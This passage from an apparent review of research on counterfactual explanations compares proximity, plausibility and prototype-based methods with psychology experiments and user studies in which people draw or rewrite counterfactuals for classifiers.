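Out of eight places, the plausibility version ranks about two lower than the proximity version on proximity and about one higher on each of the two measures of fit to the data. Its counterfactuals are also considerably more likely to work on another model. The neural network results show the same pattern. Sparsity conflicts with proximity much less than plausibility does, and Brughmans and Martens report that the sparsity and proximity versions often return the same counterfactual.

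Ranks don't show how far apart the counterfactuals are, so a loss of two places could mean an extra $100 of income or an extra $10,000. Some trade-off also follows from logic, because the closest counterfactual that meets an extra requirement can't be closer than the closest one overall. The experiment shows that the trade-off also appears in practice, even when every version works from the same two cases.

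Brughmans and Martens acknowledge that autoencoder error is biased towards the plausibility version, which optimises it, so they added the distance to the five nearest cases and the test on the other model. The unaltered neighbour beat the plausibility version on both. With the neural network, it also tied with the plausibility version on autoencoder error, at 3.93 against 3.92, so optimising that measure did no better than returning a real case. However, the distance to the five nearest cases may unfairly favour real cases, since a training case is its own nearest neighbour unless it is excluded. Like autoencoder error, this distance also measures representativeness only in the pooled sense.

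### How much depends on the classifier

*A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (Gemou, Gamba and colleagues, 2026) shows that a method's scores also depend on where the classifier puts its boundary. The comparisons so far treat the scores as properties of the method. The study used pretrained networks to convert images and text into embeddings (lists of numbers) and trained linear classifiers on top. From each embedding z, a search took small steps to raise the score of the second most likely class. The search succeeded if the predicted class changed within a fixed number of steps and a fixed distance.

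They related success to two quantities. The first is the approximate distance to the boundary,

d(z) ≈ |g(z)| / ‖∇g(z)‖

where g is the gap between the scores of the two most likely classes. The second, local support, is the distance from z to its 20th nearest case in the target class, so a smaller number means stronger support. For the applicant at (4,4), the first is the distance to (5,5), and the second, using the nearest accepted case instead of the 20th, is the distance to (8,3).

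The search succeeded more often near the boundary, and adding local support improved the prediction of success. Model accuracy explained much less. On handwritten digits, two models whose accuracy differed by one percentage point had success rates 65 points apart. Part of that gap may come from the set-up, because both models had the same distance limit but their embeddings may differ in scale.

A second experiment avoids this problem by retraining only the linear classifier on the same embeddings. On film posters paired with plot summaries, success varied by up to 59 points between classifiers whose accuracy differed by at most two points. It varied much less elsewhere, with a range of 6 points for one model of chest X-rays. A method's success rate on one classifier may therefore be a poor predictor of its success on another that is equally accurate.

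Gemou and colleagues conclude that boundary distance and local support jointly determine whether a nearby change is both possible and realistic. Their evidence for support is weaker than this suggests, because their search ignored it. Whether the search crossed the boundary depended only on the starting point, the classifier's weights and the search limits, so support can help predict success but can't have caused it. Support matters more for judging whether a successful change is realistic, and they count crossings into sparse regions separately as "unsupported flips".

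In two examples with digits, the ordinary search failed, but a search with an added term that pulled it towards real members of the target class succeeded. The second search also used rescaled steps and a rescaled distance limit, so the added term may not explain its success. Both searches ran on embeddings, where a successful change need not correspond to any realistic image or text.

### Scoring methods on what they optimise

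The circularity that Keane and colleagues noted also affects comparisons between methods. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, points out that researchers design a method to satisfy particular measures, often by including them in its loss function, and then show that it beats older methods on selected measures. Because many of the measures conflict, a new method can usually outperform older ones on some of them.

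Van Looveren and Klaise tested several versions of their loss on digits. The version with only the prediction and distance terms gave the sparsest counterfactuals, which they call unsurprising because they measured sparsity with that same distance term. Average IM1 fell from 1.56 for this version to 1.36 with the autoencoder term added, and to 1.16 with the prototype term added instead. The improvement from the prototype term is less circular than the sparsity result, because that term doesn't directly minimise IM1. But the prototype term and IM1 both rely on autoencoders, the first to move the counterfactual towards the target class and the second to check that it got there, and Kareem and colleagues found that a noisy image can still have a good IM1.

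Researchers can reduce the circularity by scoring a method on measures it doesn't optimise, as Brughmans and Martens did, but those measures may not track what people find plausible. Schut, Key and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, call realism poorly defined and hard to measure. They used IM1 instead of human judges because human evaluation is hard to do at scale and too slow for repeated tuning. These are sensible reasons to use a score during development, but they don't show that the score measures realism.

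Computing more scores also can't settle which method produces more plausible counterfactuals. If the prototype-guided method does better on IM1 and PIECE does better on Moran's I, a third score would only add another definition of plausibility. Even if all the scores agreed, they could all miss something that people care about. Kareem and colleagues therefore plan a user study to test how far people agree with the measures.

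## Psychological experiments on plausible alternatives

Psychologists asked people about imagined alternatives decades before Wachter and colleagues proposed Min-Edit. These earlier experiments can show what people's judgments of plausibility depend on, which a computed score has to assume. However, they deal with missed flights, car accidents and embarrassing moments, so they can't test a method for explaining classifiers.

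### Similarity to what happened

*Counterfactual Plausibility and Comparative Similarity* (Stanley, Stewart and De Brigard, 2017) tests a psychological version of Lewis's idea by asking whether people find an imagined alternative more plausible when it seems more similar to what actually happened.

The analysis included 44 people, who each described 34 events from the past five years of their lives, half of them good and half bad. A week later, they saw the title and place of an event with the word "Better" or "Worse" and had 12.5 seconds to imagine it turning out that way. For example, someone who had tripped over a backpack in a chemistry class imagined jumping over it. The next day, participants imagined the same alternatives again and rated each from 1 to 7 on several scales, including plausibility, similarity to the memory and ease of imagining.

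Alternatives that seemed more similar to the memory also seemed more plausible. The correlation was 0.42 for worse outcomes and 0.41 for better ones, so similarity accounted for about 17% of the variation in plausibility. Ease of imagining correlated less strongly with plausibility, at 0.15 and 0.22 respectively. These correlations favour proximity, but most of the variation remains unexplained, and the average ratings fit the pattern less well.

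| Memory | Imagined outcome | Average similarity | Average plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | better | 3.99 | 4.31 |
| Good | worse | 2.72 | 4.23 |
| Bad | better | 2.86 | 4.17 |
| Bad | worse | 3.25 | 4.31 |

For good memories, similarity was 1.27 points lower when people imagined a worse outcome than when they imagined a better one. Across individual ratings, each extra point of similarity went with about 0.4 extra points of plausibility, so plausibility should have been about half a point lower too. The actual difference was 0.08. Imagining a worse outcome may have raised plausibility in some other way, but the correlation can't show that similarity makes an alternative plausible.

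*Perceived similarity of imagined possible worlds affects judgments of counterfactual plausibility* (De Brigard, Henne and Stanley, 2021) provides better evidence of cause and effect, from seven studies with 6,405 participants. When people attended to differences between the imagined world and the actual one, they saw the two as less similar and tended to find the counterfactual less plausible. Attending to what was identical had the opposite effect. Thinking about differences may also remind people of reasons an event couldn't have happened, so similarity may not be the only thing that changed.

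Perceived similarity is therefore very different from the distances in Min-Edit. The L1 distance between (4,4) and (5,5) is 2 regardless of what the applicant is thinking about. If a bank pointed out everything that stayed the same, the applicant might find (5,5) more plausible, but the computed scores would not change.

### Similar or merely likely

Alternatives that are similar to reality are often likely too. *Cognitive neuroscience of human counterfactual reasoning*, a review of the field, states that the alternative is a small deviation from reality "and is therefore probable". Stanley and colleagues didn't collect separate ratings of likelihood, so their participants may have rated an alternative as plausible mainly because it was likely, rather than because it was similar to reality.

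In *Causal inference shapes counterfactual plausibility* (2023), participants learned about a fictional animal's diet and then answered questions such as how much it could plausibly have eaten instead on a day when it ate one berry. The results suggest that when the amount eaten gave a clue about an underlying cause, participants inferred the cause and used it to judge the alternatives.

Suppose the animal eats very little when it's ill and a lot when it's well. Eating one berry suggests that it was ill, so two berries is a plausible alternative and twenty is not. Two is also closer to one, but it is plausible because an ill animal might well eat two berries. A distance measure would also pick two without any information about the illness, but it would give the wrong answer whenever the likely alternatives are not the nearest ones.

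### Fit with what people know

Connell and Keane (2006) argue in *A Model of Plausibility* that a scenario is plausible when it fits what people already know. It is most plausible when several pieces of knowledge support it, the explanation connecting its events is simple, and people don't have to assume anything that the scenario doesn't mention.

They tested a computer model of this theory on judgments from their earlier experiments. Participants had read pairs of sentences and rated each scenario from 0 (not at all plausible) to 10 (highly plausible). The examples below begin "The dress snagged on a nail". The ratings are averages for each type of pair, not for these examples.

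| Link between the sentences | Example of a second sentence | People | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | The silk ripped. | 7.8 | 8.3 |
| Description | The silk was priceless. | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| Sequence in time | The silk glittered. | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| None | The silk shrank. | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The model searches a store of facts for chains of conditions that would explain the second sentence. Its rating is higher when there are more chains and lower when they are long or rely on something hypothetical. Three chains with an average length of three give a rating of 6.5, and a fourth raises it to 7.1. If one of the three is hypothetical, the rating is 6.1. For a dropped cup that smashes, the model finds 11 chains and gives a rating of 8.7, compared with 9.8 from people. For a dropped cup that floats, it finds no chains and gives a rating of 0, compared with 2.0 from people.

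Across 60 sentence pairs, the model's ratings correlated at 0.776 with people's, accounting for about 60% of the variation. Connell and Keane didn't adjust the store of facts to fit the ratings, and they tested the model on different pairs from those they had used to develop it. However, they chose the formula partly because it matched human judgments well. Some of the agreement must also come from the large differences between the four types of pair, so the 60% figure is weak evidence of how well the model ranks scenarios of the same type.

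This evidence favours representativeness, but people know about causes as well as which things tend to occur together. Connell and Keane (2004) varied the wording of the same events so that the words were more or less likely to appear in similar contexts. This did not reliably affect plausibility, but the type of link between the events did. The comparison with data density is loose, because words that occur together aren't the same as events that do. Still, the result suggests that a density estimate could miss part of what people use to judge plausibility.

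Connell (2004), in *Making the Implausible Plausible*, found that people's ratings of an implausible scenario could change if they were encouraged to connect its events. A counterfactual's plausibility may therefore depend on the explanation that comes with it as well as the features it changes.

Connell and Keane also give an example that counts against a simple version of prototypicality. A small winged creature that can't fly but nests in trees shares its size, wings and nesting place with typical birds. A large winged creature that can't fly and nests on the ground shares only the wings, but it may seem a more plausible bird because not flying goes together with nesting on the ground. The paper uses this example as an illustration and does not test it.

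The main limitation here is that the sentence pairs weren't counterfactuals. Participants had no actual event to compare the scenarios with, so proximity couldn't affect their ratings. Goulding and Friedman (2021), in *Possibility judgments may depend on assessments of similarity to known events*, suggest that similarity may matter even in such cases, but they mean similarity to what people already know, which is closer to representativeness than to proximity.

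### Undoing an accident

People can also reveal which alternatives seem natural by producing their own. In *The Simulation Heuristic* (1981, published as a book chapter in 1982), Kahneman and Tversky gave students a story in which Mr Jones brakes for an amber light on his way home, although he could easily have driven through. When the light changes he sets off, and a teenager on drugs drives a truck into his car and kills him.

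In the "route" version, Mr Jones left work at his usual time but took an unusual route along the shore. In the "time" version, he took his usual route but left early. Students completed the sentence "If only..." as his family and friends might have. The table shows what the students changed in their first answers.

| Change | Time version | Route version |
|---|---|---|
| His route | 8 (13%) | 33 (51%) |
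| When he left work | 16 (26%) | 2 (3%) |
| Stopping at the amber light | 19 (31%) | 14 (22%) |
| The truck driver | 18 (29%) | 13 (20%) |
| Something else | 1 (2%) | 3 (5%) |

(The answers add up to 62 and 65, although the paper gives the group sizes as 61 and 62.)

Of the 59 answers that changed the route or the time, 49 (83%) replaced the unusual value with the usual one. The tendency was much stronger for the route (33 of 35 answers) than for the time (16 of 24).

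Nobody wrote that Mr Jones would have survived if he had reached the junction two or three seconds earlier. If arrival time were a feature, Min-Edit would search for this kind of change, because it is tiny and prevents the accident. The students' answers therefore count against numerical distance as a measure of plausibility. They also don't support a simple rule that people undo whatever was least probable. Kahneman and Tversky point out that the least likely condition for the accident was the two vehicles meeting at that exact moment, and students didn't focus on removing it.

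Kahneman and Tversky compare imagining alternatives to cross-country skiing. Removing something surprising is like going downhill, and adding something surprising is like climbing. They propose that an exception is psychologically closer to the norm than the norm is to the exception. L1 and L2 distances can't have this property because they are the same in both directions.

The preference for restoring what is normal doesn't account for every answer. Mr Jones's family recognised that he often braked at amber lights, so the 33 students who had him drive through were changing one of his habits. They may have thought of what most drivers would do, since "normal" can refer to different groups. Answers also depended on whose point of view the students took. In another version with more detail about the teenager, 68% of students who answered for his relatives removed him from the scene, compared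 with 28% of those who answered for Mr Jones's relatives.

Closeness matters more in another of their scenarios. Two men arrive at the airport 30 minutes late for different flights. One flight left on time, and the other was delayed and left five minutes ago. In the student sample, 96% thought the man who had missed his flight by five minutes would be more upset. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that he can more easily imagine having caught it. Perhaps the difference in minutes mattered here because the story drew attention to it, whereas students had to think of a change for Mr Jones themselves.

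The flight question measured expected emotion and the accident task measured which alternatives came to mind, but neither measured how plausible an alternative was. In experiments with 468 and 77 people, Morales-Torres, Miceli and De Brigard (2026, *Plausibility in episodic counterfactual thinking does not depend on the difficulty*) found that the alternatives participants imagined first were also the most plausible. This gives some support to treating the students' first answers as plausible. But later alternatives were no harder to imagine, which casts doubt on the idea that people judge plausibility by how easily they can imagine something.

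### From normal to typical

Kahneman and Miller (1986), in *Norm Theory*, developed these ideas into a general account of what people regard as normal. On their theory, an event brings to mind similar experiences and imagined alternatives. Together, these determine how available each possible value of a feature is, meaning how readily it comes to mind. The normality of a value v is then

normality(v) = availability(v) / highest availability of any value

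so the most available value has a normality of 1.

For example, suppose that thinking about Mr Jones's journeys brings to mind nine on his regular route and one along the shore, all equally strongly. The regular route has a normality of 1 and the shore route has 1/9, or about 0.11. If five journeys on a third route also come to mind, both values stay the same, but the shore route's share of the journeys, which is one way to estimate its probability, falls from 10% to about 7%. Normality therefore differs from probability, even though common events are often normal.

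Kahneman and Miller tested how normality affects expected regret. They described two men who had each given a lift to a hitch-hiker and been robbed. One almost never picked up hitch-hikers, and the other often did. Of 138 people, 88% expected the man who had made an exception to feel more regret. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) replicated this result and a similar one about a car accident in two preregistered studies with 684 participants in total. The finding is therefore fairly secure, but it concerns regret, not plausibility.

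The closest link to prototypicality is Kahneman and Miller's proposal that the most normal value for a category serves as a prototypical value. In the worked example, if every accepted case is equally available, the most normal accepted values are 9 for x1 and 3 for x2, and (9,3) is also the class average.

The accident story gives this little support, and fits PIECE only loosely, because the routine that students restored was Mr Jones's own. These experiments didn't test whether people also prefer a prototype of the target class, so that remains an inference. A person's routine can easily differ from the prototype. An applicant whose income has dropped this year might think, "if only I had earned what I usually earn", but the bank might have refused the application at that income too.

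People sometimes prefer alternatives that are less normal. Kahneman and Miller describe an unpublished study in which people changed one card to alter the result of a game. Strong hands are rarer than weak ones, so making the hands more normal would usually mean weakening the winning one. Most people strengthened the losing hand instead. Kahneman and Miller interpret this as a tendency to change things towards an ideal. If the same holds for loans, applicants might prefer a counterfactual that describes an unusually strong application to one that describes an average accepted application.

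In another task, people saw the body weights of ten weightlifters and the most that each had lifted, with one surprising entry. Among those who corrected a single number, 86% changed the weight lifted rather than the athlete's body weight. Kahneman and Miller conclude that people more readily imagine a different effect than a different cause. Explaining a classifier is different, because a counterfactual explanation has to change the causes (the applicant's features) to get a different effect (the decision).

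## Experiments in which people draw counterfactuals

Kahneman and Tversky let students change whatever they liked about Mr Jones's day, and the answers showed which alternatives came to mind. Similarly, Delaney and colleagues showed people images that a neural network had misclassified and asked them to edit each one so that the network would classify it correctly. They compared the edited images with the counterfactuals that four methods generated for the same misclassifications.

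### The editing task

Delaney and colleagues trained the same type of network on two datasets. The network trained on handwritten digits reached 98.93% accuracy and misclassified 107 test images. They chose 50 of these at random. The network trained on doodles of bicycles, giraffes, helicopters, mushrooms and pizzas reached 97.02% accuracy and misclassified 447, and they chose 30 of these.

Forty-two computer science students edited the digits, and another five edited the doodles in a pilot study. They used a digital pen and eraser on an enlarged copy of each image. If the network had misclassified a 5 as a 3, for example, they saw both labels and were asked to make changes "to help the program correctly label the image as a 5". Half of the students who edited digits were told to "make the smallest possible changes needed" for the same purpose. Everyone had three practice trials, but participants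 didn't see how the network classified their edited images, so they couldn't tell whether a change had worked.

Participants produced 2,250 images in all. Each method produced at most one counterfactual per query, so Delaney and colleagues averaged the human responses to each query for their comparisons. A "human" digit in their results is a composite of 42 drawings, apparently including those from the group with the stricter instruction.

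### Larger edits than most of the methods made

People changed the digits much more than Min-Edit, CEM-PN or Van Looveren and Klaise's method did, by both L1 and L2 distance. Revise, however, changed them even more than people did by L1, and by L2 the difference between Revise and people was not statistically reliable. Results for the doodles were much the same, although Revise found no counterfactual for many of them.

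Participants with the stricter instruction made significantly smaller edits than the others, but Delaney and colleagues report that these were still larger than the machines' edits (presumably those of the three methods that stay close to the query). They conclude that people don't minimise their edits as much as the methods do, even when asked to.

The equipment alone would have produced some of this gap. Min-Edit can check the network's score for every candidate and alter all 784 pixels by amounts too small to see. A student with a pen cannot check every candidate's score, and even the shortest stroke made a visible change, because the tool added or removed ink and each pixel of the original covered about 21 by 21 pixels of the canvas. Even a student who fully agreed that closer counterfactuals are better would have made larger edits than Min-Edit.

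Participants also had to guess where the decision boundary was. In the worked example, suppose an applicant at (4,4) knows that x1 + x2 must be more than 8 and thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 8 to 14. Moving to (5,5), which sums to 10, would have a one in three chance of success, while moving to (7,7) would be certain to succeed. People who can't see the boundary therefore have good reason to make large edits, whichever counterfactual they would find most plausible.

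The experiment shows that people draw different counterfactuals from the ones these methods generate. It provides weaker evidence that people find close counterfactuals implausible.

### Most representative on some measures

Delaney and colleagues also conclude that people's counterfactuals were much more representative of the target class than the machines'. The table gives the scores for digits first, then doodles.

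| Measure | People | Min-Edit | CEM-PN | Van Looveren and Klaise | Revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout mean (higher is better) | 0.94 / 0.71 | 0.62 / 0.34 | 0.59 / 0.19 | 0.66 / 0.31 | 0.33 / 0.16 |
| Dropout standard deviation (lower) | 0.11 / 0.15 | 0.33 / 0.21 | 0.33 / 0.13 | 0.30 / 0.21 | 0.23 / 0.03 |
| IM1 (lower) | 0.98 / 1.02 | 1.01 / 1.06 | 1.00 / 1.10 | 1.01 / 1.03 | 1.04 / 0.99 |
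| Local outlier factor, centred (higher) | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.04 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.00 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.32 / 0.12 |
| R%-substitutability (higher) | 50.05 / 55.98 | 42.72 / 41.29 | 43.17 / 41.46 | 49.25 / 45.85 | 45.76 / 49.42 |

The counterfactuals people drew scored best on four of the five measures for the digits but on only two for the doodles. Their clearest lead was on the dropout mean, the network's average confidence in the target class. They also had the best R%-substitutability on both datasets, meaning that they worked best as training data for a simple classifier. But on the digits, that lead over Van Looveren and Klaise's method amounts to about 60 of the 10,000 test images.

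By local outlier factor, people's counterfactuals came third on both datasets. Revise scored 0.32 on the digits, compared with 0.06 for people, and Van Looveren and Klaise's method also did slightly better than people. Revise had a better IM1 score than people on the doodles, too. Whether people's counterfactuals are the most representative depends on the measure, so Delaney and colleagues' summary is too strong.

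The measures may disagree partly because the dropout mean and R%-substitutability both give better scores to images that clearly belong to the target class, whereas the local outlier factor appears to use neighbours from any class. People may have drawn easily recognisable 5s whose pixels did not closely match those of other images. IM1 also concerns the target class, but its scores on the digits differed little, ranging only from 0.98 to 1.04.

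The large difference in confidence is partly due to where the methods stop, since neither Min-Edit nor Van Looveren and Klaise's method is designed to maximize the network's confidence. Giving Min-Edit a target confidence of 0.95 would probably remove most of the difference, but its images might still look nothing like a person's drawing.

### Rotor blades and unfinished pizzas

Delaney and colleagues measured prototypicality by using Grad-Cos to compare counterfactuals with MMD-critic's prototypes. In both datasets, people's composites were more similar to the prototypes than any method's counterfactuals were.

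People added rotor blades to a doodle of a helicopter, whereas three of the methods changed its pixels in barely noticeable ways and Revise found no counterfactual. Another doodle was of a pizza, which the network had also labelled a mushroom. It was unfinished because the artist had run out of the 20 seconds allowed for each doodle. Participants filled in the missing parts, and the result resembled the prototypes. They tended to add ink more often than they erased it, on digits as well as doodles. Delaney and colleagues connect this with the psychologist Ruth Byrne's observation that people's counterfactuals tend to add something new to a situation instead of taking something away.

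Adding rotor blades also fits proximity, if one counts parts instead of pixels. Participants kept the helicopter's body and added only the blades it lacked. Delaney and colleagues partly accept this when they conclude that people minimize differences in a "semantic space" and not in pixels. But they measured the drawings' distance from the queries only in pixels, and used the network's internal representation of the images only to measure closeness to the prototypes.

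An experiment would need a less typical helicopter to separate the two explanations, perhaps one with an oddly shaped body and no rotor. Someone who wanted to change as few parts as possible would only add the rotor, while someone aiming for a typical helicopter would also redraw the body.

The choice of methods also limits the result, because none of the four simply aims for a prototype. Van Looveren and Klaise's search moves towards one but returns the candidate closest to the query, so being more prototypical than these methods is a low standard. A comparison with an unaltered prototype from MMD-critic, which scores a perfect 1 against itself, would have shown how far people's counterfactuals fell short of a prototype. PIECE would also have been a good comparison, because it replaces only the features that are unusual for the target class, and adding a missing rotor is close to what it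 is designed to do.

### Forty-two drawings in one

Averaging the responses can make people's edits look smaller than they were. Suppose two people each turn ten pixels from black to white, in different places. Each edited image is at an L2 distance of 3.16 from the query. The average of the two has twenty grey pixels at half brightness, so its L2 distance is only √(20 × 0.5²) = 2.24, though its L1 distance is still 10. An average response can never be farther from the query than the individual responses are on average, so averaging can't explain the finding that people made larger edits than three of the methods.

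The finding about prototypes is more vulnerable to the effects of averaging. In the worked example, suppose four people correct the application at (4,4) and choose (8,3), (10,3), (9,2) and (9,4). Each point lies 1 away from the prototype, (9,3), but the composite, which is their average, matches it exactly. The same could happen with 42 versions of a 5 that differ in slant and width.

It is hard to guess how much this mattered. The prototypes in the experiment were real images, and Grad-Cos compares how images would affect the network's training, so a blurred composite could even have scored worse than sharp individual drawings. Scoring every drawing separately and then averaging the scores would answer the question. Other researchers could do this, since Delaney and colleagues have made the data from their user studies available.

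### A 5 that was already a 5

A bigger problem is that every query already belonged to the target class. A 5 that the network misclassifies as a 3 is still a 5, so the smallest change needed to make it a 5 is zero.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, distinguish the true decision boundary, where the correct label changes, from a model's boundary. The misclassified images were on the right side of the true boundary but the wrong side of the network's. Participants knew what a 5 looks like but not where the network's boundary was, so they could only make the image more obviously a 5, without knowing when to stop.

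In a loan version of this, suppose applicants can safely repay if x1 + x2 is at least 8, but the classifier's threshold is 10. The bank should have accepted the applicant at (4,4). A loan officer who knows the real requirement but not the classifier's threshold has no reason to suggest (5,5) in particular. A strong, typical application such as (9,3) would be a safer suggestion.

The wording of the task also encouraged prototypical drawings. Delaney and colleagues describe the task as explaining the program's error to improve its later learning. People who want to teach someone what a 5 is will usually draw a clear one, and computer science students may have been especially likely to think of their edits as training examples. Delaney and colleagues also write that people "actually prefer" counterfactuals based on prototypes, but the participants only made counterfactuals and never chose between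 them.

The experiment didn't test whether people would still draw typical examples if they had to turn a correctly classified 5 into a 3. This task would take them across the true boundary, and they could stop as soon as the image looked like a 3. Studies of text have included such a task.

### Rewriting film reviews

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid online workers to make negative film reviews positive and positive ones negative. The revised reviews had to be coherent and contain no unnecessary changes. No classifier was involved at this stage. Rejecting bad revisions left 2,440 reviews, each with one revised version.

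Some of the edits were very small. One worker made a positive comment negative by writing that the world of Atlantis was "supposed to be" fantastic. Others added sarcastic quotation marks, replaced adjectives or changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. These edits show that people can make small changes when there is a true boundary to cross, but not that they prefer to, because the instructions asked for small changes.

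The workers often disagreed about what to change. Kaushik and colleagues gave each review to two people and divided the number of positions both had edited by the number at least one had edited. If one person edits words 3, 7 and 12 and the other edits words 7, 12 and 20, the result is 2/4, or 50%. This overlap averaged 25.5% across all reviews, 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 words or punctuation marks, and 16.2% for the longest ones. A query can evidently have several good human counterfactuals with little in common, which is another reason to be careful with the average of 42 drawings.

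The revised reviews were also not typical of their new class. Kaushik and colleagues trained several classifiers on either the original or the revised reviews and tested them on both. The table shows the accuracy of three classifiers: a support vector machine that uses word frequencies, a recurrent neural network that processes the words of a review in order, and BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text.

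| Classifier | Trained on originals, tested on originals | Trained on originals, tested on revisions | Trained on revisions, tested on originals | Trained on revisions, tested on revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 80.0% | 51.0% | 58.3% | 91.2% |
| Recurrent network | 79.3% | 55.7% | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| BERT | 87.4% | 82.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |

The support vector machine's accuracy dropped from 80% to about the level of guessing because the workers left in many words that the original data associated with one sentiment. In that data, "horror" tends to appear in negative reviews and "romantic" in positive ones. A worker who makes a negative review of a horror film positive has no reason to change the film's genre, so "horror" stays in the review. Moving the review toward the statistical centre of the positive class would tend to remove that word. The workers seem to have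 changed only the parts they thought determined the sentiment, which is similar to adding a rotor to an otherwise unchanged helicopter.

Many of these human counterfactuals would be useless for explaining the support vector machine, because it put only about half of the revised reviews in the class that the worker was aiming for. The other half were invalid, since they describe the true boundary between positive and negative reviews rather than the classifier's. Delaney and colleagues don't report how many individual drawings changed the network's answer. For the digits, the average confidence of 0.94 suggests that most of the composites did, but the average was lower for the doodles, at 0.71.

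Even coherent counterfactuals written by people can be detectably unlike the original data, depending on the task. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell revised reviews from original ones, and it was right 77.3% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. It may have relied on mixtures such as genre words that suggest one label and adjectives that suggest the other. In a second task, workers edited one of two sentences to change whether the second followed from the first. There, BERT did about as well as always guessing that a pair was revised.

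### Experts, and a method that edits text

Crowd workers may take shortcuts that experts would avoid. Gardner and colleagues therefore recommend that the people who built a dataset write the counterfactuals themselves. They did this for ten datasets, making small changes to test cases, and these changes usually altered the correct label. For example, a true sentence about two chow dogs in a pair of photographs became false when "cats" replaced "chow dogs" or "three" replaced "two".

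Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the editing so that the edits wouldn't reflect any one model's quirks. Models that did well on the original tests did much worse on the edited cases, with drops of up to 25%. The researchers gave no formula for distance and relied on experts to judge what counted as similar but meaningfully different. The edits could therefore be a source for the perceptual measure of distance that proximity needs, although they were collected to test models, not to study similarity.

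People's edits of text are also close in size to a machine's. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, developed a method that hides the words with the most influence on a prediction and has a language model fill the gaps, given the target class. The method searches for a small share of words whose replacement will change the classifier's prediction. They measured edit size as the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the original text.

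On film reviews, people changed an average of 0.149 of the text and the method changed 0.179, or about 30 and 36 words in a review of 200. The edited texts were about equally fluent. People made slightly smaller changes than the method, the reverse of the result with Min-Edit on images. Part of the reason must be that changes to an image's 784 pixels can be invisible, while a method that has to produce fluent sentences can't make changes too small for readers to notice.

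But the people and the method generally changed different parts of the review. Two counterfactuals can be equally close to the query and equally fluent, yet suggest different reasons for the classification. Similarly, Revise moved about as far as people did by L2 distance on the digits, but that doesn't mean its counterfactuals were similar to theirs.

### Explanation goals

In the journal version of their paper, Delaney and colleagues propose that "explanation goals" account for the difference between human and machine counterfactuals. An explanation like this is plausible given the task. Min-Edit searches for the smallest change that alters one network's answer, while the participants were trying to help a program label images correctly, and a clear example is more helpful for that than a borderline one.

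Work on training data gives this some support. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated "loose" counterfactuals of film reviews, with larger and more natural edits than minimal methods make. Adding these to the training data improved sentiment classifiers, in some settings by more than adding human-edited reviews did. Large edits can therefore be useful for training, but it doesn't follow that people would find the results more plausible as explanations.

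Explaining the drawings by people's goals makes the instruction part of the explanation rather than a flaw in the experiment, but it also narrows the conclusion. If people drew typical 5s because they wanted to help the program, the drawings don't show what makes a counterfactual plausible in general. An engineer who wants to know why the network misclassified the digit might prefer a small change near the boundary. The 2022 version calls the human drawings a "ground truth" that can show definitively whether machine counterfactuals are plausible. The journal abstract drops the term, which is an improvement, because a ground truth that changes with the purpose can't be the single standard for every method.

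The account also does not solve the measurement problems. Knowing people's goals does not show whether averaging made the drawings look more typical, or how a method that aims directly for a prototype would have scored.

The experiment also can't test the account, because all the participants had the same goal. The two groups differed only in whether the instructions asked for the smallest possible changes, and this changed the size of the edits. A better test would give groups the same images but different purposes, perhaps asking one group to help the program learn and another to show a colleague what had misled it. Both groups could also be asked to move some correctly classified images into another class, to show whether the true label matters too. Comparing the drawings with the film reviews wouldn't isolate the effect of purpose, because those studies also differed in material, instructions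 and target.

Delaney's doctoral thesis, *Post-Hoc, Contrastive, Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Time Series and Image Data* (2024), concludes that the properties of good explanations don't readily carry over from tabular data to images and time series. The same caution applies to carrying findings from images over to tabular data. Nearly everyone would add the missing rotor to a drawing of a helicopter, but few people know what a typical accepted loan application looks like, so applicants asked to edit their own might have no prototype to aim for.

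## Experiments in which people learn from counterfactuals

In learning experiments, researchers give people counterfactuals and measure how well they can then predict or control the model. This tests whether people learn from counterfactuals, whereas having people draw corrections to misread digits shows only what corrections they would offer.

### Feeding aliens

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, tested whether people learn more from counterfactuals that fit the data. They knew of no earlier user study that tested this directly. Two of them had proposed the density-constrained method described earlier, and all three expected the constraint to help people learn.

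Participants played a game in which they ran a zoo for aliens, starting with a pack of ten. In each of 12 rounds, they chose between zero and six leaves of each of five plants, which made the pack grow or shrink. They were not told which plants mattered. After every second round, they saw their last two diets, the effect of each, and a diet that would have worked better in each case. They had to stay on this screen for at least ten seconds, and the ten best players earned a bonus. The setting was invented so that no player would start with more knowledge than another.

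Under the hidden rule, growth increased linearly with the amount of plant 2, but only if the diet contained one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5. Plants 1 and 3 had no effect. A decision tree trained on examples of this rule predicted the growth rate for each player's diet. It applied up to four yes-or-no tests, such as whether the diet had at least four leaves of plant 5, so it could predict at most 16 different rates. The game multiplied the size of the pack by the predicted rate, which lay between 0 and 2, but always kept at least two aliens in it.

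The two groups differed only in the diets the game suggested. One group saw the closest counterfactual, found with a version of the Min-Edit loss. The other group's counterfactual also had to come from the tree's training data. In the loan example, the first group would see (5,5) and the second (8,3).

Suppose a player feeds the aliens two leaves of plant 2 and five of plant 5. The condition on plant 5 already holds, so the closest better diet adds more of plant 2 and changes nothing else. If the training data don't include that diet, a player in the second group sees the nearest better diet in the data, which may also change the amount of plant 1 or 3.

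### Bigger packs, but only at the end

Kuhl and colleagues recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. They excluded 26 for rushing, failing attention checks or giving uniform answers, which left 40 in the closest group and 34 in the training-data group.

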